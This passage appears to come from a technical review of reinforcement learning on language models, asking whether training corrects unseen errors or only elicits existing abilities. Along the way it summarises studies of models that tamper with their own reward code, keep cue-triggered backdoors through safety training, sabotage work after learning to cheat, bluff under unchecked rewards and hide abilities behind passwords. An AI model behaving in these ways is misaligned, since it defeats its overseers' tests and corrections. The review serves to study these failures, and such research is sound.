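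A shared cause should also let corrections spread, and Wang and colleagues found that they do. They took the version of GPT-4o that had learned from insecure code and trained it on correct code for 35 steps of four examples each. (They give the total as 120 examples, though 35 × 4 is 140.) Afterwards, only 0.1% of its answers to the test questions were misaligned, a single ambiguous case. Training on correct health advice instead worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned. None of this training data mentioned the malicious answers, so they were strictly unseen errors.

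Training on health advice did not fully repair the model, which ended up more likely to write insecure code than the model trained on correct code. This matches the three-weight example, where training on one context reduces the shared cause but leaves the weight specific to the other context unchanged. The repair is also elicitation, because GPT-4o had behaved well before its training on insecure code. Wang and colleagues warn that their result doesn't mean light training can remove every kind of misalignment.

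Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, question how robust this repair is. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples were enough to restore good behaviour, and the second round of risky advice then had little effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, they could misalign the repaired model again. Their abstract says that the rapid repair itself also largely disappeared, but the experiments they describe still show it after this change.

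Repairs can also be incomplete when the two behaviours are only loosely connected. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) trained models on a series of tasks with exploitable rewards, beginning with sycophancy (agreeing with the user's political views). Some of the models later rewrote the code that calculated their own reward, without being trained to do so. A model trained on the whole series did this in 45 of 32,768 attempts. Retraining models not to exploit the early tasks made tampering less common but did not eliminate it.

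### Errors that depend on context

The weight for long proofs in the first example never changes, because it is inactive whenever the grader gives feedback. The same can happen with an error that occurs only when a cue is present. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) studied models that misbehaved only when the prompt contained a certain cue. Standard safety training, which did not include the cue, left this behaviour in place, and it persisted most in the largest models. The models used the same parameters for all prompts, so sharing parameters is not enough for a correction to spread.

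Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained the trigger into their models, but a similar division can arise unintentionally. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's training process. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to sabotage work and cooperate with malicious users. Safety training on ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved as an agent, when it used tools to carry out longer tasks. Safety training on a wider range of situations helped.

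These cases suggest that correcting one error also corrects an unseen one when the two share a cause and the model does not distinguish situations the overseer checks from those she does not.

In one experiment from *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes. Of these, 20% were for fish dishes and contained poison, while the rest were harmless and had no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary test questions. But it gave misaligned answers, unrelated to recipes, 8.7% of the time when asked about being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, and 4.3% of the time when asked about making quick money in the maritime industry.

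They also mixed insecure code with harmless chat data. After training, they asked the usual test questions with and without an instruction to answer as a Python string. The instruction made the prompts look more like the insecure training data. The table shows how often the answers were misaligned.

| Model | No instruction, up to 90% insecure code | Python instruction, 20% insecure code | Python instruction, 90% insecure code |
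|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

The harmless data hardly reduced the misalignment in prompts that resembled code. It seems to have taught the models when to behave well. A model that can tell chat from code fits the mixed training data best by behaving well in chat and badly in code.

In a further experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code and then on helpful, harmless chat answers. The models could then pass the standard tests, but prompts with coding cues still produced misaligned answers, even after 10,000 chat examples. Wang and colleagues' repair with fewer than 200 examples therefore looks less complete, since such prompts might have revealed misalignment that their questions missed. However, one of Wang and colleagues' repairs used correct code, which shares its context with the insecure code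 and so might have removed some of the misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues' chat examples left.

Some developers use *inoculation prompting*, which adds a statement to the training prompts that makes the bad behaviour acceptable, for example that cheating is allowed on this task. Training is then less likely to give the model the character of someone who cheats against the user's wishes. Dubiński and colleagues found that this prevented misalignment on ordinary prompts, but that statements of a similar form could bring it back, even when they had the opposite meaning. This effect was weaker when the models trained on their own outputs or on examples that included reasoning. Anthropic has used the method in reinforcement learning, which probably involves both.

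An overseer rarely knows which contexts the model distinguishes. Few people, for example, would have thought to test a recipe assistant with a question about a fishing trip.

### Reasoning that the reward never checks

RLVR usually checks only the final answer, but its reward may also improve the reasoning if the answer depends on that reasoning, because better answers would then require better reasoning.

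Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured this by cutting the reasoning short at each token and asking the model for an answer at once. Let p_k be the probability that it gives its final answer after the first k of T reasoning tokens. Then

causal importance = (1/T) × Σ JS(p_k, p_T)

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If the model gives its answer a probability of 90% before it starts to reason and 90% throughout, the result is zero, and the reasoning had no effect. Their other measure, sufficiency, is the share of cases in which a second model gives the same answer from the reasoning alone as from the reasoning and the question together.

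When Qwen2.5-3B was trained on 40 different tasks, including geometry and matrix manipulation, accuracy generally improved, but the causal importance of its reasoning fell on 19 tasks and the sufficiency of its reasoning fell on 17. Both measures reliably rose only where accuracy increased by more than 50 points. On tasks where both ended up low, training the model to answer without any reasoning worked about as well. The reasoning and the answer were only weakly connected on those tasks, so rewarding the answer would not be expected to improve the reasoning. Training on a small number of good worked examples before reinforcement learning raised both measures. Rewarding the measures directly also raised them, without lowering accuracy.

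A reward of this kind may improve a model's reasoning on one task and make it less substantive on another. On the geometry task, the trained model wrote out equations and used them to calculate its answer. On the matrix task, its reasoning shrank to a vague plan even as its accuracy rose, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference in reasoning.

### Bluffs that always earn a reward

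Bottman and Oblomkov study an error that the reward cannot detect. A model has to say whether a program is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must also give an input on which the program fails, which a checker can confirm by running the program. If it answers "correct", it receives a fixed reward b without any check, so it gets b even when it is bluffing about a buggy program. An honest attempt on a buggy program gets r only if the program fails on the model's input, which happens with probability p.

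An attempt therefore earns p × r on average. If p is 0.735, as it was for one of the models before training, r is 2 and b is 1, the average attempt earns 1.47. In a group with four bluffs and four attempts, the expected mean reward is 1.235, so on average bluffs get an advantage of −0.235 and attempts get +0.235. (Bottman and Oblomkov leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation.) Training makes bluffs less likely, even though a bluff earns its full reward every time, because an honest attempt earns more on average.

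Across the seven settings, no run with pr/b above 1 ended with the model giving up on honest attempts. When the ratio was below 1, bluffing usually took over. On the logic task, with a ratio of 0.95, all four runs with a working checker became mostly honest again, giving the honest answer in 68% to 85% of cases where a bluff was possible. The control runs replaced the checker with a lottery that had the same average payoff, and every run with a ratio below 1 collapsed into bluffing. The checker helped because it rewarded only valid attempts, so the model got better at making them and p rose from 0.77 to about 0.87.

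This is an exception to the argument about unseen errors, since the reward never marks a bluff as a mistake. It is possible only because the checker can confirm the honest alternative. It is also hard to call this error correction, because the models could tell many of the cases apart before training. In ten runs on the logic task that ended in bluffing, the models stopped giving the honest answer but kept the information behind it. A classifier that Bottman and Oblomkov had fitted to the model's activations before reinforcement learning still ranked the two kinds of case correctly 92% to 99% of the time.

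Overlap between questions also changed answers that were already right. Learning to answer "correct" on correct programs makes the model more likely to bluff on buggy ones. In the logic task, this caused an early decline in honest answers. With ratios of 1.07 and 1.25, the share of honest answers fell from 99% to between 84% and 94%, then rose to between 94% and 98%.

Training on one behaviour can also make another worse. When the ratio was 3, two programming models found more bugs but also called more correct programs buggy. They recognised 80% and 74% of the correct programs before training, but only 45% and 52% after 100 steps. When one of these models trained on buggy programs alone, it recognised none of the correct ones by step 30. Buggy and correct programs have a lot in common for the model but require opposite answers, so correcting its answers on one kind causes errors on the other.

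An overseer could measure such gradient overlaps before training without knowing the right answer to each question, because the gradients depend only on the model and the prompts. But she would still need to know whether the same change is desirable for both behaviours.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

When two models share the same starting weights, one can pass a trait to the other through data in which people see no sign of it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) prompted a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that did not fit the required format and trained a copy of the original model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. The effect usually disappeared when the two models had different starting weights.

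The linear example helps to explain this. Let d be the difference between the weights of the model that wrote the data (the teacher) and those of its student. For an input x, the student's output differs from the teacher's by d · x, so a step that imitates the teacher changes the student's weights by η(d · x)x. The part of this change that points towards the teacher is proportional to

d · η(d · x)x = η(d · x)²

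which is never negative. Imitating the teacher on any input therefore cannot move the student away from it, and usually moves it closer, even if the input has nothing to do with owls. Cloud and colleagues prove a similar result for a small step in a neural network, provided that the two models start from the same weights. In two networks with different starting weights, the same parameter can have different functions, so moving closer to the teacher's weights need not reproduce its traits.

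Such number sequences may contain information about owls even if a person reading them finds none. The same is true of errors, so filtering the data may not stop an error from passing to the student. A correction could spread in the same way, but only if the teacher no longer makes the error.

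## Tests that separate error correction from elicitation

To tell error correction from elicitation, researchers need to know what the model could do before training, and one answer per question under one prompt doesn't show that.

### Better prompts for the untrained model

The easiest test is to try other prompts and sampling settings on the untrained model. If one of them produces the same gain as training, the training elicited an ability the model already had. For example, Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed to convert 100 to base six in a story problem but answered correctly when the problem was worded more plainly.

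The scoring rule also affects the comparison. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) counts a response as correct if any boxed expression in it is correct. With this rule and its sampling settings, untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B scores 64.5% on MATH-500, compared with 49.4% in Shao and colleagues' evaluation. From this higher baseline, training on correct rewards adds 13.0 points instead of 29.1, which leaves much less improvement to explain. The two groups also trained differently, so scoring may not account for the whole difference.

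Failing to find a better prompt is weaker evidence than finding one, because nobody can try every prompt. Few people would have guessed that mock Latin adds 19.4 points. A fair comparison also gives the trained model the better prompt, since the trained model may improve with it too.

### Repeated attempts

Some abilities show up only occasionally under any prompt. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

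pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a probability p = 2% of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts (pass@64) is 1 − 0.98⁶⁴ = 73%. If training raises p to 60%, the model has become far more reliable, but it could already find the answer before training.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used this measure to argue that current RLVR gives models no fundamentally new reasoning abilities. They compared Qwen and Llama models before and after RLVR on mathematics, and Qwen-based models on programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On MinervaMath, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128. In another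 experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

Training can raise average pass@1 while lowering average pass@256 if it helps with some problems and hurts with others. Suppose the untrained model solves one problem 2% of the time and another 1% of the time. Its average pass@1 is 1.5% and its average pass@256 is 96%. If training raises the success rate on the first problem to 60% and lowers it on the second to zero, average pass@1 rises to 30% and average pass@256 falls to 50%.

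For comparison, Yue and colleagues also tested distillation, in which a model learns from reasoning written by a stronger model. A distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored clearly above the base model at every k, so the test can detect new abilities. But on AIME 2024, the base models also solved nearly all the problems that the RLVR models solved. Later results are slightly less one-sided. In *Flat-RLVR* (2026), GRPO made 5.4% of problems newly solvable but lost 6.3% of those that the base model could solve.

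Pass@k has little meaning when there are few possible answers. On yes-or-no questions, random guessing gives a pass@10 of 99.9%, so pass@k cannot distinguish error correction from elicitation in most experiments on weak-to-strong generalization.

#### Why pass@k can fall despite new abilities

Chen and colleagues argue that a fall in pass@256 doesn't show that a model has learned nothing new. Training often uses eight rollouts per problem. If one of the eight is correct, the natural estimate of the model's chance of solving the problem in one attempt is 1/8, which makes pass@256 equal to 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, or almost exactly 1. More training on that problem can barely raise its pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied and so lower pass@256 on other problems. GRPO skips groups in which every rollout fails, so nearly all its updates come from problems with at least one correct rollout.

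They therefore trained a model only on problems where all eight rollouts had failed, without the step that makes GRPO skip such groups. The reward marked every sampled answer wrong, so the updates could only make those answers less likely. Pass@256 still rose above the untrained model's level on difficult benchmarks.

During ordinary RLVR, Chen and colleagues also tracked problems that the untrained model had failed 256 times in a row. Some became solvable early in training, but a larger number of previously solvable problems stopped being solvable. A model with a 0.5% success rate on a problem fails 256 times in a row 28% of the time, so some of the new successes could be luck, which they analyse separately.

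Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG) gives the most weight to problems with few or no successful rollouts. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Test | Training | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | None | 64.5% | 90.8% | 96.2% |
| MATH-500 | GRPO | 77.5% | 88.3% | 93.0% |
| MATH-500 | BBG | 75.6% | 91.6% | 96.6% |
| AIME 2025 | None | 7.4% | 26.4% | 53.3% |
| AIME 2025 | GRPO | 10.8% | 26.3% | 46.7% |
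| AIME 2025 | BBG | 9.9% | 32.0% | 63.3% |

This is good evidence that training doesn't have to reduce the range of problems a model can solve, but weaker evidence that it extends that range. The gain at k = 256 on AIME 2025 was three questions out of 30, and on two other benchmarks BBG stayed within 0.2 points of the untrained model.

#### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A model that makes hundreds of attempts can also reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore count an attempt as correct only if an automatic judge also accepts the reasoning. (This is a different Wen from the one who studied human evaluators.) By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model did better after RLVR than before at every k up to 1,024.

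To explain this, they let α be the chance that correct reasoning leads to the right answer, β the chance that faulty reasoning does, and q the share of responses with correct reasoning. With large groups of rollouts, GRPO gives correct reasoning an average advantage of

(1 − q)(α − β) / σ

where σ is again the standard deviation of the rewards. If α is greater than β, training favours correct reasoning even though the reward checks only the answer. The difference α − β has the same role as J in the equation for noisy rewards, so it too can hide a particular flaw, in this case one that nearly always leads to the right answer.

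The result doesn't show that the reasoning was new, because at q = 0 there is no correct reasoning to reinforce. Yue and colleagues also checked by hand the 25 hardest school mathematics problems that their untrained model solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. These problems were probably easier than those behind Wen and colleagues' claim, so both findings could be correct. The automatic judge might also have scored untrained models lower for untidy writing.

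#### Longer training and earlier starting points

Some researchers report larger gains from different training schedules. Liu, Diao and colleagues (*ProRL*, 2025) trained for longer on a wider range of tasks, and report success on some that the base model failed however many attempts it made. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when it started directly from a pretraining checkpoint. When the model had first learned from worked solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning mainly made it more reliable. However, a rise in pass@32 is only modest evidence of new ability, because increasing the chance of success on each attempt from 1% to 10% raises pass@32 from 28% to 97%.

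*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) takes the opposite view, that ordinary RLVR can only exploit, preserve or collapse what the base model already contains. This describes training on a single prompt well, but it is less convincing for training as a whole, because learning on one problem can make another solvable.

### Fresh problems and other model families

Problems written after a model's release rule out memorised answers. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, training with correct rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B above its performance ceiling before this training on newly generated arithmetic problems. The model's responses before and after training shared more wording on MATH-500 than on the new arithmetic, which fits the idea that training on MATH-500 brought out remembered text.

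If a reward helps Qwen but not Llama, the gain probably depends on Qwen's pretraining. The comparison does not show whether the gain comes from a memorised answer, a useful habit or a real mathematical skill.

Changing the numbers in a familiar kind of problem is also a fairly weak test of ability. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) used Countdown, a puzzle in which numbers are combined to reach a target, and classified solutions by their structure. The two halves of (a + b) × (c + d) can be worked out separately, for example, while a − (b × (c + d)) has to be worked out from the inside. After reinforcement learning, the models could solve puzzles with more numbers than in training and use structures they had not practised. They learned balanced structures first and still did poorly on those with most of the operations on the right.

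*OMEGA* (2025) tested whether models could go beyond recombining familiar steps. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on polygon rotation by nearly 70 points, from a starting point of 13%, but in most settings accuracy stayed near zero on problems that required a new strategy. These results suggest that models learn to combine skills more easily than they discover new ones.

### Models with a known hidden ability

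Researchers can also hide an ability in a model and see what it takes to recover it. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a weaker model otherwise. A few good demonstrations were often enough to recover the hidden ability without the password, and recovering one ability could also unlock others. Reinforcement learning often worked even without demonstrations.

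Fast recovery is therefore a sign of elicitation, because a model that learns to program well from a handful of examples must already have had most of the ability. Slow or failed recovery is harder to interpret. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues hid abilities with a method that was harder to undo. Prompts still recovered the abilities on multiple-choice questions, but only further training recovered them on a programming task. Someone who tried only prompts would have wrongly concluded that the model couldn't do that task.

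### Examples in the prompt

Examples in a prompt don't change a model's weights, so they are a useful comparison for training. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) replaced the correct labels in such examples with random ones. Accuracy barely fell on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks in 12 models, including GPT-3. Film reviews with random labels still show that the texts are reviews and that the answer should be "positive" or "negative". A model that can already judge reviews may need only this information.

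Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separated recognising a task from learning it. To measure recognition, they gave the examples random labels, from which the model could not learn the task. To measure learning, they replaced each label with its own arbitrary symbol, so the model had to work out what the symbols meant from the examples. Recognition did not improve much with larger models or more examples, but learning did.

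In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed the labels instead, so that positive reviews were labeled "negative". Small models largely ignored the reversal, while large ones could follow it. The finding that random labels do little harm may therefore not apply to more capable models, which may follow an overseer's systematic mistakes instead of ignoring them.

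A gain from a prompt shows elicitation only if the prompt doesn't supply the missing skill. A prompt that teaches long division step by step may let a model divide for the first time, even though its weights stay the same.

### Controlled starting points

In most experiments, researchers don't know exactly how likely the model was to behave correctly before training. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, varied this probability directly. The task was to produce a particular film quotation. They trained one version of each model to produce it more often and another to avoid it, then rewarded every version for producing the exact quotation.

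| Model | Unmodified, before → after RL | Probability raised first, before → after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% → 99.9% | 28.75% → 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% → 10.0% | 14.04% → 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% → 0.71% | 7.96% → 92.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% → 0.00% | 42.8% → 100% |

The versions trained to avoid the quotation all started at 0.00% and stayed there, because they never produced anything to reward. A model with a 3.52% chance of producing the quotation in each rollout produces it at least once in 25% of groups of eight rollouts, compared with 4% of groups for a model with a 0.48% chance.

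A reward that gives partial credit can help when a model rarely gets the right answer. Clay and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single AIME question, which it initially answered correctly 3.92% of the time. Rewarding only the right answer raised its accuracy to 10.2%. When a judge also rewarded each of five intermediate steps, accuracy rose to 92.2%. They conclude that detailed rewards can teach behaviour that the base model almost never shows.

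That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. With a 3.92% success rate per attempt, the untrained model would have solved the question within 64 attempts about 92% of the time. The version that really started at zero learned to earn partial credit but never reached the right answer. The judge also knew the steps of the correct solution, so the reward carried far more information than an overseer could give about an error she doesn't recognise.

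Clay and colleagues also found that training with random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts raised the scores of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while training with them on 10,000 varied chat prompts barely changed its score on one mathematics test and lowered it on another. They argue that random rewards on a narrow set of prompts strengthen the model's usual answers, which helps if those answers are right. This doesn't fit well with their finding that a version of OLMo 3, whose usual answers were mostly right, fell from 86% to about 32% on school mathematics after random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts.

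#### Choosing between known methods

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) controlled which methods a model knew. They used arithmetic modulo 11, in which numbers start again from 0 after 10, and replaced the numbers with unfamiliar symbols so that ordinary arithmetic would help less. Some problems asked for the result of a series of steps. Others gave the result and asked for the starting number, for example "add 3, then add 1, and the result is 3". Working backwards gives 3 − 1 = 2 and then 2 − 3 = −1, which is 10 modulo 11. Working forwards means writing the equation x + 4 = 3 and solving it.

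One group of models learned only the forward method, another only the backward method, and a third learned both but chose between them at random. All three groups solved about 80% of short problems. Reinforcement learning on longer problems then brought the first group to about 60% and the second to about 50%, while the third reached at least 95%. The third group had mainly learned which method to use for each kind of problem, but it also made fewer mistakes when using the right one.

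No model discovered a method it had not been shown, even though the reward was always accurate. The experiment used small models and one artificial task, so longer training or a different task might have produced a discovery. But it shows how a large gain can come from better choices between existing methods, much like Qwen's switch from words to code.

### A difference of degree

One objection to all these tests is that a language model gives every possible output some probability, so it could already produce any correct answer. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even choosing tokens at random would produce a correct solution given enough attempts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the probability of producing a particular 200-token solution this way is 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. If that counts as an ability, every model can already solve every problem, and error correction is impossible by definition.

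A related argument concerns information. The question "What are the prime factors of 8,051?" fully determines its answer, 83 and 97. In Shannon's sense, training therefore cannot add information about the answer for anyone who has the question. But training can make a model able to work it out. Mao and colleagues express this difference with a measure of usable information, which depends on what a limited set of predictors, V, can extract from the model's internal state Z:

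usable information = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | Z)

Y is the answer, and H_V(Y) is the smallest average error, in bits, that any predictor in V can achieve without seeing Z. H_V(Y | Z) is the smallest average error when the predictor sees Z. Suppose there are 1,024 equally common answers. Without Z, the best predictor gives each a probability of 1/1,024, for an error of 10 bits. If Z doesn't help, the usable information is zero. If training changes Z so that a predictor can give the right answer a probability of one half, the error falls to 1 bit and the usable information rises to 10 − 1 = 9 bits, even though the question already contained the answer before training.

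A model can therefore improve even if its reward contains no information about correctness, but random rewards won't necessarily improve it.

Researchers can estimate this kind of information with probes, which are simple classifiers. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) planted mistakes in mathematical reasoning and trained probes to detect them from a small OLMo-2 model's internal state. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probes scored between 0.798 and 0.840 at all 13 stages of RLVR, with no clear improvement. The model's pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and its pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. This supports elicitation, but accuracy rose so little that there may have been little internal change to find.

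A workable criterion has to set limits before training, such as a range of prompts, a set of fresh problems and a budget of, say, 256 attempts per problem. If the untrained model gets a problem right with one of these prompts or by majority vote, later success on that problem is elicitation. If the untrained model never gives the right answer within the budget, but the trained model gives it in most attempts across several training runs, that is strong evidence of error correction.

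Many cases lie between these two. A model may find the right answer in 2% of its attempts but lose every vote to a common wrong answer. Only someone with an answer key could pick out the right attempts, so training the model to give the right answer reliably counts as error correction under the definition used so far. However, this is weaker evidence of a new ability than success on a problem the model had never solved.

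### The tests applied to each mechanism

The table shows the results of these tests for the main mechanisms and, for comparison, ordinary RLVR. A dash means that no clear result was found. One important missing result is pass@k under random rewards, which Mao and colleagues leave to future work.

| Mechanism | Untrained model with better prompts or votes | pass@k before and after | Fresh problems or other models | Known starting ability | Most likely explanation |
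|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate rewards (RLVR) | Explains part of the gain | Often falls at large k, though some new problems become solvable | Gains on new arithmetic | Success depends on the starting probability | Mostly elicitation, some error correction |
| Randomly wrong labels | – | – | Theory covers new inputs | Chess models started with no knowledge of the game | Error correction |
| Noisy but informative rewards | – | – | Qwen tolerates more noise than Llama | – | Depends on the starting model |
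| Weak supervisor's labels | Five correct examples often match training | Uninformative with two possible answers | Gains in language and image models | Image models had features but no class names | Mostly elicitation |
| Random rewards | A Python prompt gives about 70% of the gain | – | No reliable gain on new arithmetic, a few large gains in OLMo-2 | Results depend on the model and prompts | Mostly elicitation, OLMo-2 unresolved |
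| Wrong answer key | No better than a format reward once the key is cleaned | – | Little benefit outside Qwen | – | Elicitation |
| Model's own votes | Sometimes beats the initial vote, but that baseline was low | – | Gains in Qwen and Llama | – | Mostly elicitation |
| Training on easier problems | A few easy examples in the prompt recover most of the gap | pass@128 fell in one study | Gains on larger planning problems | – | Mostly elicitation |
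| Repair of emergent misalignment | – | – | Cues from the harmful training can bring it back | The model behaved well before that training | Elicitation |
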